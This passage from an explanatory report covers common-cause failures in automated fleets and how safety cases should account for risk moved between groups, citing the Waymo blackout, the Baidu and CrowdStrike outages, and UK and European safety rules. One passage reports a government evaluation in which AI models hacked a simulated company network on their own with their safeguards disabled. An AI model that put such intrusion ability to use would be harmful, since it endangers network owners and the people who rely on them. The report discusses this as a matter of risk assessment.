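If *β* is 10 per cent, each machine's 1 per cent daily risk consists of a 0.1 per cent chance of a shared failure and a 0.9 per cent chance of a failure of its own.

| | Independent (*β* = 0) | Partly shared (*β* = 10%) | Fully shared (*β* = 100%) |
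|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Days when 10 or more machines fail | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Even when few failures have a shared cause, those few account for most of the risk of a large failure. With a *β* of 1 per cent, all 100 machines would fail together once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. An analyst who treated the trucks' faults as independent would have left the large accident out of the invented mine's table and the tail off its F-N curve.

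Shared failures can also cause more deaths than independent ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. Suppose that a city's emergency services can work around ten stalled vehicles a day, but each additional one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death, for example by delaying an ambulance (these figures are also invented). Independent failures would kill practically nobody. Fully shared failures would kill about one person every three years, because on one day in 100, 90 more vehicles would stall than the services could work around. Multiplying the average number of failures by a fixed harm per failure would miss this difference.

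Shared faults also weaken back-up systems. If a truck has two brakes that each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If 10 per cent of each brake's failures instead come from a shared cause, both fail together about once in 900 attempts. Adding a third brake barely helps, because all three would still fail about once in 1,000 attempts.

*β* is hard to estimate. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the international standard IEC 61508 derives it from a checklist of 37 questions, which gives 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for parts such as valves, and 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computers between them. They report criticism that the scores seem arbitrary and that even the designers find many of the questions hard to answer. The standard also deals with only a few redundant parts in one safety system, so its ranges may be far too low for a fleet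 of thousands of vehicles that run identical software. The model is too pessimistic in assuming that a shared cause disables every unit, since real events usually disable only some of them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

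More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Fortune (2025) put the number of Waymo cars in the city in the hundreds, so the authority's figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

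The root cause was the power cut, not a fault in the cars, and the main coupling factor was the group of people who answered the cars' requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the United States. Suppose 700 cars ask for help during a day and each request takes one minute to answer (both figures are invented). If the requests are spread evenly, they keep less than one operator busy, but if they all arrive at once, 70 operators need ten minutes to clear them. By then, some of the cars will have reached another junction where the traffic lights are out.

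Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The requests made each car safer on ordinary days but left the whole fleet dependent on the same few people during a blackout. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed, and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law now requires companies to connect callers from emergency services to a person within 30 seconds.

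Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that someone may need to move particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent.

Stalled robotaxis were only part of the problem, because the dark traffic lights also held up human drivers. Waymo blames the lights for most of the gridlock. It also says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers do. If that is right, the robotaxis could have made the city's roads safer over the year even if they made them more dangerous that night.

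Koopman and Widen had already asked what robotaxis would do in an earthquake, and Koopman now thinks regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with one, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The blackout is evidence of how the cars can fail, but we can only infer how many people they would endanger after an earthquake.

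### Failed systems and false signals

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), which could mean a faulty update, a broken server or a lost connection. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stranded for hours and that online videos showed other vehicles hitting some cars from behind. Nobody was reported injured, but a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a serious collision.

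In the clearest case of a faulty update, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres lost systems on the same day, although they had little in common except the software. No driverless fleet is known to have had an update failure on that scale, but Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before engineers could reverse it. They add that such an event could invalidate forecasts based on a fleet's early record, because those forecasts assume that failures are random and independent.

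Ships, aircraft and many driverless vehicles also rely on satellite navigation. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them for every receiver in range. In June 2017, at least 20 ships in the Black Sea received false positions that placed them at an airport. In April 2024, two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia turned back because of interference, and the airline suspended the route for about a month. Pilots needed the satellite signal to land at Tartu, whereas most airports offer another method.

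Nobody was hurt in either case. A ship's officer can look out of the window and see that the ship isn't at an airport. A crewless ship would have to detect the error by comparing the signal with radar, cameras or its own record of speed and direction. A small shift in position would be harder for a person or a machine to notice than an absurd one.

### Deliberate attack

Unlike a random fault, an attack can be timed to do the most harm. An attacker who finds a weakness in software that many machines run may also be able to use it against all of them, which makes *β* a poor guide to the risk. In an automated mine, someone who took over the control room's computers might be able to direct every truck on the site.

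AI models have quickly become better at breaking into computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, which had no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model failed every time. In April, another company's model had been the first to complete the institute's much easier test, on a small and weakly defended network.

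The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict what the public versions will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits. No security team was watching the network or responding. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, although they had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. However, the institute regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

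The simulated company did commercial research and had no trucks or ships. To hurt people through a remotely run fleet, an attacker would usually also have to get from the office network into the system that controls the machines, then defeat any protection on the machines themselves. A switch that physically cuts a truck's power would still work after a break-in, as long as someone was there to use it. The test is strong evidence that company networks are easier to compromise than they were a year ago, but weaker evidence about attacks on machinery.

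*Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the agency issued its annual report in November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in known weaknesses. Defenders use AI too. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 weaknesses in a month. A mine whose trucks can't easily stop for an update may benefit less from such fixes than an office does.

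### When could it become a catastrophe?

The robotaxi outages were disruptive but far from catastrophic. The argument that automation could lead to a catastrophe is an inference from how such systems fail and how many organisations might come to rely on them.

Hospitals, power companies, water companies and freight firms could all build their systems on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model could stop all of them at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four sectors stops on one day in 1,000. If the causes are independent, all four stop together once in a trillion days. If 10 per cent of each sector's stoppages come from a fault in a model they all use, they stop together about once in 10,000 days, or every 27 years.

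This example probably exaggerates the danger in one way, because organisations that use the same model surround it with different software, update it at different times and give it different tasks, so a fault in the model need not stop them all. But it understates the danger in another way, because a model can also keep running and give the same wrong answer everywhere. People notice quickly when a system stops, but they may not notice an error for weeks. Using a second AI system to check the first adds little protection if both run the same model, because they share a cause of failure, like the truck's brakes, and may overlook the same mistake.

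A failure in one system can also cause a failure in another, which Rausand and Lundteigen treat as a separate type called a cascading failure. The San Francisco blackout had elements of both types. The power cut stalled many cars at once, and some of them then delayed firefighters trying to reach the fire that had caused the outage. Such chains could grow longer as essential services depend more on one another's automated systems.

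A long outage is more likely to kill people if few can still do the work by hand. Individual operators lose skill without practice, but a society can also run short of people who ever had the skill. Suppose a country has 1,000 driverless trucks and only 200 people who can still drive one, and each truck needs four drivers to run around the clock (invented figures). If one mine with 50 trucks loses its automation, those 200 people can keep it running. If the whole country loses it, they can still run only 50 trucks, and the other 950 stand idle. Companies that have tested their backup plans separately may all be counting on the same 200 people. Some machines, such as the cabless trucks at China's Huaneng Yimin mine, can't be driven by hand.

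Idle ore trucks cost money but seldom kill anyone. A water treatment plant, a pharmacy's supply chain or a power grid can't stop for long without putting people at risk. The danger depends on how long the outage lasts compared with the supplies on hand. A hospital with a week of medicines can cope with a two-day failure of its automated deliveries. It may not cope with a month-long failure, and even six weeks of training for new staff would take too long to prevent a shortage.

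An error also has more time to do damage when nobody is on site. In San Francisco, emergency workers could walk up to at least two of the stalled cars and move them. If an automated plant with nobody on site began adding too much of a chemical to drinking water, the error would continue until a sensor detected it or customers fell ill. A faulty update could cause the same error at many plants.

Human workers have common causes of failure too. An epidemic can keep thousands of drivers at home, and fog can lead many of them to misjudge the same road on the same morning, so a fair comparison would not give them a *β* of zero. But people in different places seldom all make the same mistake at once, and they can often improvise when their usual tools fail, so a shared failure is less likely to disable all of them.

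### One fix for every machine

Shared software also lets a company correct every machine at once, faster than any city could retrain all its human drivers. After the blackout, Waymo updated its whole fleet to cross dark junctions more decisively. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager says the company can now notify all its cars of a regional outage, so they don't need to request help at each dark light. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that putting the same computer driver in every car lets the whole fleet learn but also creates a source of common-cause failure.

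Correcting the software for a whole fleet can prevent many crashes. Suppose that 100 vehicles each meet a confusing road layout once in 1,000 days and crash every time (these figures are also invented). The fleet would average one crash every ten days, or about 36 a year. If engineers correct the software 30 days after the first crash, the layout will cause about four crashes in total. Human drivers with the same weakness would keep crashing until each had learned about the layout.

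A correction helps most when a fault appears in one machine before the others. It comes too late if the fault hits the whole fleet at once, and it may not reach machines that have stopped working. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. If the machines were trucks or ships, crews would have to recover them, possibly at many sites on the same day.

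Companies can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few machines first. If an update would make trucks fail within a day, a trial on one truck limits the damage to that truck. But the trial won't reveal a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as a citywide blackout. It also delays urgent fixes. If attackers already know about a weakness, the rest of the fleet stays exposed during the trial, so the company has to judge whether the attackers or its own update is the greater danger.

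## Is a lower total enough if someone else bears more?

Koopman and Widen report that the transport researcher Noah Goodall imagined self-driving cars that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The cars would save 900 lives overall, but Goodall thought people might not accept them. The same problem arises whenever automation lowers some people's risk and raises others'. Most of the debate has been about cars, because they share streets with people who never chose to go near one.

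### The case for the lowest total

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that companies should deploy self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers, by perhaps 10 per cent. Human drivers would go on killing people while companies waited for nearly perfect cars. Early deployment would save an estimated 500,000 lives over fifty years compared with a more cautious policy, according to Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Early use would also help engineers improve the cars.

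This position gives every life the same weight. A regulator who banned the cars in Goodall's example would save 100 pedestrians but let 1,000 car occupants die. Nobody could name the people in either group in advance.

Most people who walk also ride in cars, so the same person can gain more safety in the car than she loses on foot. In an invented example, a typical resident has a 50 in a million chance each year of dying in a car and a 10 in a million chance of dying on foot. If automation halves the risk in the car and raises the risk on foot by a tenth, her total risk falls from 60 to 36 in a million. The total for a neighbour who never rides in a car rises from 10 to 11 in a million.

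The main practical difficulty is knowing when cars are 10 per cent safer. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that was 10 per cent safer would need to drive roughly 20 billion miles for an even chance of showing it with 95 per cent confidence. Waymo's fleet had driven 270 million miles by June 2026. Differences in injuries and minor crashes can be measured sooner, but Koopman and Widen doubt how well they predict deaths. A regulator who followed Kalra and Groves would therefore have to rely on a forecast, and might approve cars that turned out to be worse than human drivers.

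### No group worse off

A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission took a stricter view. According to Koopman and Widen, its first recommendation was that no category of road user should face a greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. It also suggested that automated vehicles should behave in ways that reduce existing inequalities in risk, for instance by leaving cyclists more room.

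The argument for this rule is that adding up lives treats gains and losses as if they went to the same person. The passenger gets a safer journey, but the pedestrian gets only the added danger, and a pedestrian who dies gains nothing even if ten passengers are saved.

The German government's 2017 ethics commission combined the two ideas. Its second rule made a lower total a condition for licensing automated cars, and its third accepted unavoidable remaining risks if the cars met that condition. For crashes a car can't avoid, its ninth rule forbids weighing one life against another or sacrificing people who don't benefit from the automation. A car could not swerve away from a tree and into a pedestrian to save its passengers. The commission left open whether a car may sometimes act to reduce the number of innocent people it harms.

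A fleet could obey the ninth rule in every crash and still hit more pedestrians than human drivers do, perhaps because its sensors detect them poorly at night. The European recommendation would forbid that outcome, but the German rules, as Koopman and Widen describe them, would not clearly forbid it.

Taken literally, though, the European rule would keep automated cars off the road if they saved 1,000 occupants a year but killed one more cyclist, even though 999 fewer people would die overall. Governments accept such exchanges elsewhere. In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander mention compulsory vaccination, which lowers total deaths but harms a few vulnerable people.

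The result also depends on how an analyst divides people into groups. Suppose automation changes nobody's risk, and a regulator checks 20 groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group will appear worse off. Using fewer, larger groups reduces false alarms but can hide real harm, such as harm to wheelchair users when they are grouped with all other pedestrians.

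Defenders of the rule can reply that the added risk is usually avoidable. A company whose cars save 1,000 lives can probably afford to make them better at detecting bicycles, so the rule would lead to a redesign more often than to a ban. That is a good answer if a fix exists and doesn't take long. If no fix exists, a strict ban is very hard to defend. A weaker rule would allow a small added risk if the company showed that it could not reasonably remove it, and would require a stronger justification for a larger one.

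### Miners and passers-by

People judge risks by more than numbers. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission observe in their full joint report that people more readily tolerate a risk that is familiar, that they chose or that brings them a clear benefit than one that is new, strange or imposed on them.

Such differences can justify treating a miner and a passer-by differently even when their risks are equal. A miner who consents to a danger has weighed it against things that matter to her, which no analyst can do for her. The mine is her living, and her pay gives her a share of the gain. If danger raises her wage, her employer also has a reason to make the job safer. Her power to leave makes her consent and pay meaningful, since someone who can't refuse a job can't bargain over it. A passer-by usually has none of these protections.

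Money is not the main obstacle in the invented mine. Recovery workers there face a yearly risk of death 2 in 10,000 higher than drivers used to. Suppose a former driver accepts an extra $2,000 a year, also an invented figure, for that added risk. The mine is then paying $10 million per expected death. At the same rate, it would owe each of the 2,000 people who use the public road $5 a year for their added risk of 5 in 10 million, or $10,000 in all. It could easily afford this. But if road users get the money whether they want it or not, they haven't consented to the risk by accepting it.

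Workers' consent can be weak too. A miner in a remote town with one employer may be free to resign only in theory, and she may misjudge the danger. Menon and Alexander say informed consent requires an accurate idea of the risk. Paradoxically, they say, the people most likely to believe that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers are also likely to bear more of the risk, because they have less economic power, while the developers who decide how a vehicle behaves may not be exposed to it at all.

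### Several tests at once

Koopman and Widen (2024) regard a lower total as necessary but not sufficient. They want automated vehicles to meet six tests together:

- The vehicle causes less harm than human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions.
- It moves as little risk as possible between groups, and none on balance to vulnerable ones.
- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it drives defensively.
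- Its developer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours is free of unreasonable risk, or as safe as is reasonably practicable.
- Its developer deals with ethical concerns such as openness, accountability and the blaming of operators.

To show why a total can mislead, Koopman and Widen imagine cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. In another of their examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. A good record would not excuse a human driver in court for doing the same. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get "a coupon for one free homicide". American regulators also tend to act on particular faults. Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs, regardless of the cars' overall safety record.

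The requirement for a comparable vehicle guards against what they call a risk subsidy, in which another safety device hides the harm that automation does. Suppose that people driving older cars have 10 fatal crashes per billion miles, people driving new cars with automatic emergency brakes have 7, and computers driving the same new cars have 9. The manufacturer could truthfully say that its automated cars have 10 per cent fewer fatal crashes than the cars now on the road. But the brakes produced the whole improvement, and the new cars are more dangerous with a computer driving than with a person driving.

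Risk transfer changes who gets hurt, while a risk subsidy means crediting automation with a safety benefit that comes from something else. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis in which Goodall estimated that early users of one driver-assistance feature crashed 11 per cent more often with it on than with it off. Their cars were still said to be much safer than the average American car, which had fewer safety devices.

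A subsidised car may still be worth having if people can get the brakes only by buying the automation. If they can buy the brakes separately, the car should be compared with a human-driven car that has them. The owner of the invented mine had a similar option, since fitting automatic brakes to crewed trucks would have lowered expected deaths as much as removing the drivers.

Much of Koopman and Widen's case is a prediction about what the public will accept. They cite research suggesting that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that a car four times as safe should stay off the road. If every test is mandatory, failing one could block a car that would save many lives, and Koopman and Widen concede that limiting risk transfer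 may reduce the total benefit. Their approach does have the practical advantage that an inspector can check before launch whether a developer follows safety standards, without waiting for 20 billion miles of driving.

### Sharing out the reduction

Menon and Alexander don't choose between these positions. They describe ten ways to set priorities among risks, which they call risk profiles, and ask developers to state which they used. Two of the profiles concern fairness. Under *fairness in improvement*, developers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. Under *fairness in outcome*, they try to bring all risks to a similar level, so they work on the highest first.

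The invented figures below show yearly deaths in three groups of a million people each, under the two approaches and under a design that only minimises the total.

| | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 20 | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Lowest total | 5 | 44 | 21 | 70 |
| Fairness in improvement | 5 | 25 | 45 | 75 |
| Fairness in outcome | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 |

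The design with the lowest total breaks the European rule, because four more pedestrians die. Both fair designs satisfy the rule, but total deaths are five or ten higher, depending on the design. Car occupants gain nothing under fairness in outcome, and cyclists are still nine times as likely to die as car occupants under fairness in improvement.

Another profile, *long-term benefit*, accepts more risk now in return for less later. A company would need this argument to deploy cars that were still worse than human drivers, though Kalra and Groves don't, because the cars they consider would be safer from the start. Koopman and Widen regard such a deployment as a risk transfer too, from future road users to present ones, who would bear the danger for a benefit that might never arrive. Menon and Alexander say that accepting a higher short-term risk is not current good practice. They would allow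 it only with an explicit justification, and only to refine another approach.

They also think developers should tell the public about such choices. If a car protects its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk, both groups should know. Publishing the choice would let pedestrians object to it, though it would not mean they had consented.

### Robotaxi crashes by victim

Waymo's crash record can be used to test whether self-driving cars move risk onto people outside them. In September 2026 Waymo published results for 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas. It reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo also gives separate figures for three groups of people outside cars, and its safety page lists the number of crashes avoided. The last two columns of the table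 are rough calculations from those figures.

| Crashes that injured | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Crashes that still happened | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93% | 87 | about 7 | 85–97% |
| Cyclists | 86% | 56 | about 9 | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 36 | about 8 | 64–92% |

The ranges account for chance in Waymo's small numbers of crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow. Still, all three groups are much safer even at the low end. On this evidence, Waymo's cars pass both tests, a lower total and no group worse off, at least for these groups and for injuries in crashes, and Goodall's example remains hypothetical.

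Waymo's announcement has no separate figure for people inside cars. The nearest evidence is an earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars were involved in injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at junctions 96 per cent less often than human drivers, with a range of 87 to 99 per cent. Most of the people at risk in these crashes are in cars.

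The baseline is Waymo's estimate for an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. Matching the cities matters because risk varies so much by road type. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A mismatch that large could produce almost all of an 82 per cent reduction. The average driver also includes drunk and distracted people, and people in old cars without automatic brakes, so part of the reduction could be a risk subsidy. Automatic brakes alone are unlikely to explain all of it, since they would have to prevent about four in five injury crashes.

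An independent study supports the overall result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles. Robotaxi companies report even trivial bumps, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They excluded 78 per cent of the automated vehicles' incidents as too minor.

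IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate is based on only about 64 crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent from chance alone. Other cars also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended cars driven by people. Koopman and Widen had worried that robotaxis might brake so unexpectedly that people behind would keep hitting them.

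In *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Lewinsky reports that injury crashes fell by 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure, but that Austin was an exception to the lower crash rate. An average over four cities can hide a city whose residents gained little. The results also apply only to Waymo, which chooses to publish how far its cars drive. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors without the same figure from them.

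### Delayed emergency crews

Crash data leave out people whom robotaxis harm without hitting them. The San Francisco Fire Department's 74 reports of robotaxi interference concern patients waiting for an ambulance and people in burning buildings, and Waymo's figures cover neither group. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The Tenderloin is also one of the city's busiest areas for emergency calls, so robotaxis may have been no more likely to obstruct a crew there than elsewhere. Comparing incidents per call in each district would show whether they were.

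The delays probably have little effect on the total. Earlier Waymo figures showed 35 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths across its cities. Delays would have to cause similar harm to cancel that benefit, and none of the 74 incidents is known to have injured anyone.

But someone who waits longer for an ambulance can be worse off even if the roads are safer. These patients may not be using the road, so under the European rule they would count as a separate group only if the regulator thought of them. Better behaviour around emergency vehicles could remove the conflict without giving up any of the reduction in crashes.

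### What British law requires

Britain's approach has moved from a warning about vulnerable groups to a draft rule. The UK government asked the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission to advise on self-driving vehicles. When the commissions asked how safe the vehicles should be, 24 of 89 respondents preferred "safer than the average human driver" and 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful human driver". Most of the others proposed variations or alternatives.

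Groups representing pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that automated vehicles should not put these road users in more danger than they already faced. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the commissions agreed it was important not to increase the risk to particular groups, and expected any safety standard to reflect public authorities' legal duty to promote equality. They treated a lower total risk as the minimum, but left the choice of standard to ministers because it was a political question.

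The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under the sixth, vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Others cover the people most at risk in a collision and safe behaviour around the emergency services.

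The word "disproportionate" makes this weaker than both the European rule and the department's own explanation that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The draft doesn't explain what an increase must be proportionate to, so a cyclists' group and a manufacturer could interpret it in opposite ways. Suppose 400 pedestrians a year were dying before Goodall's cars arrived (an invented figure). A hundred more deaths would be a large increase relative to the pedestrians' existing risk, but small relative to the 1,000 occupants saved.

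The draft sets a stricter baseline, comparing self-driving cars with British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow the rules, in similar places and circumstances. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver (also an invented figure), Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would shrink to 64 per cent, and a car only 10 per cent better than average would fail.

The department decided against a numerical target, partly because Britain will have too few automated vehicles at first to produce reliable statistics. Officials will judge how a vehicle behaves before authorising it, then report on the whole fleet each year. Harm to a small group, such as cyclists, could take a long time to appear in those reports. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had only about 65 injury crashes with cyclists over the distance its cars covered, and a new British fleet will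 drive much less.

The consultation closed in September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The principles will apply to roads and other public places. The law commissions had recommended leaving quarries, ports and other sites with restricted access to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. So a driverless truck in a quarry would have to meet the ALARP test, and on a public road it would also have to meet the rule about groups.

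## How should an AI safety case account for risks that move?

A safety case for the claim that driverless trucks have made a mine safer has to cover everyone whose risk has risen. British guidance, an American standard and two frameworks from the University of York each deal with part of this task.

### What existing guidance requires

British employers must reduce risks to outsiders, as well as to their own staff, to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, published by HSE, applies this duty to "employees and others not in their employ" when the danger comes from the employer's work and is reasonably foreseeable. The duty also covers dangers that a safety measure creates. In HSE's example, platforms that catch falling tools protect passers-by, but scaffolders could fall while putting them up.

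HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* similarly advises designers not to let a measure against one hazard disproportionately increase the risk from others. It also advises them to consider the balance of risk between workers and the public, and the risks people run in normal operation to prepare for an emergency. A weekly test of a truck's emergency stop, for example, might put a technician beside the truck 52 times a year to guard against a rare event.

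The guidance is weaker on who bears the risk. Letting an employer subtract the public's added risk from the workers' gain treats the two groups as one. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) does set outer limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It regards risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Under its limit for major accidents, one that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which also date from 2001, but does not intend to change the principles behind these limits.

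UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of a self-driving vehicle to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. Koopman led the drafting. The standard's long checklists prompt the developer to consider passengers, pedestrians and other road users, as well as the people who maintain the vehicle. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the case still hold once the vehicle is in use. But UL 4600 leaves the ethics of release decisions outside its scope and sets no acceptable level of risk, so it doesn't limit how much more danger any of these groups may bear.

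In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023), Porter, Habli and colleagues at York use the form of a safety case to argue for a broader claim, that it is ethically acceptable to use a system for a given purpose. The developer considers what each affected group gains, what risk it still bears and how far the system limits its freedom to choose. The claim depends on all three being distributed equitably. If one group took on risk and got nothing in return, that would count against the system even if total harm fell. There is no formula for what is equitable, so two honest developers could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

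*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines this ethics argument with technical arguments about the whole system and its machine-learned parts. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) framework covers general-purpose models as well as narrow systems such as a truck's obstacle detector. It helps a developer organise an argument, but someone still has to estimate how much risk each group bears before and after the change.

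Menon and Alexander (2017), in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a separate "ethics case" to explain why developers accepted more of one risk in return for less of another. They also rule out accepting more risk in return for benefits outside safety, because ALARP gives no credit for those benefits. A mine, for example, can't justify a surveyor's added danger by pointing to cheaper ore.

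### Deciding what to count

A procedure that fills these gaps can start with the baseline. HSE tells employers to compare each option with the present situation or, at a new site, with an option they already know to be reasonably practicable. A mine with drivers would use its own accident record, while a new mine might use crewed trucks with automatic brakes. The owner should choose the baseline before seeing any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick the year with the most accidents.

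The next step is to set the safety case's boundary. It should cover everyone whose risk changes, including contractors, delivery drivers and people on the public road, for as long as the trucks operate. HSE also counts the danger of installing a safety measure against its benefit. Menon and Alexander add harms that no single vehicle causes, such as a traffic jam that forms because every automated car chooses the same route. An owner can leave out remote effects but should list them and explain why, so that other people can object.

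Within that boundary, the owner lists the groups exposed before the change and the groups exposed after it, with each group's size and hours of exposure. The same person may appear in both lists, for instance as a driver before and a technician after. Groups that appear in only one list need the most care. Recovery workers are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the old accident records, and former drivers because they no longer work at the mine.

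The owner then lists what the drivers did to keep other people safe and what will replace it. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. One of its examples was a robot that inspects railway lines. Participants noted that systems with human operators often cope better with trespassers. In the invented mine, part of the list might look like this:

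| What the driver did | Replacement | What the owner should check |
|---|---|---|
| Saw people on foot and stopped | Sensors and automatic braking | Do the sensors detect someone kneeling by a wheel? |
| Felt the wheels slip and slowed down | Traction sensors and records of road watering | Does the truck slow down before it slides? |
| Smelled smoke and put out small fires | Heat sensors and a fixed extinguisher | Who deals with a fire that the sensors miss? |
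| Refused to drive a faulty truck | Daily inspection | Can the inspector overrule the production manager? |

If the owner can't fill in the second column, automation has removed a safeguard without replacing it, and the estimates should include the added risk.

### Estimating the risks and testing the result

Each estimate needs a range and a list of the assumptions behind it. The regulators at the workshop wanted assurance cases to state their assumptions about the system and its surroundings. In another of the workshop's examples, a robot inspects a room containing radioactive material. The mission's assumptions are that radiation stays stable and that the charging station is outside the room, where people can reach it. If the robot breaks down inside the room, someone may have to go in to get it, so the case also needs an estimate of that person's risk.

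Suppose the owner of the invented mine sets a worst plausible value, also invented, for each risk. The last column gives the total expected deaths a year if only that risk is at its worst value. Before automation, the total was 0.025.

| Group or event | Best estimate | Worst plausible value | Total if only this is at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery workers | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Other pit workers | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
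| Road users | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
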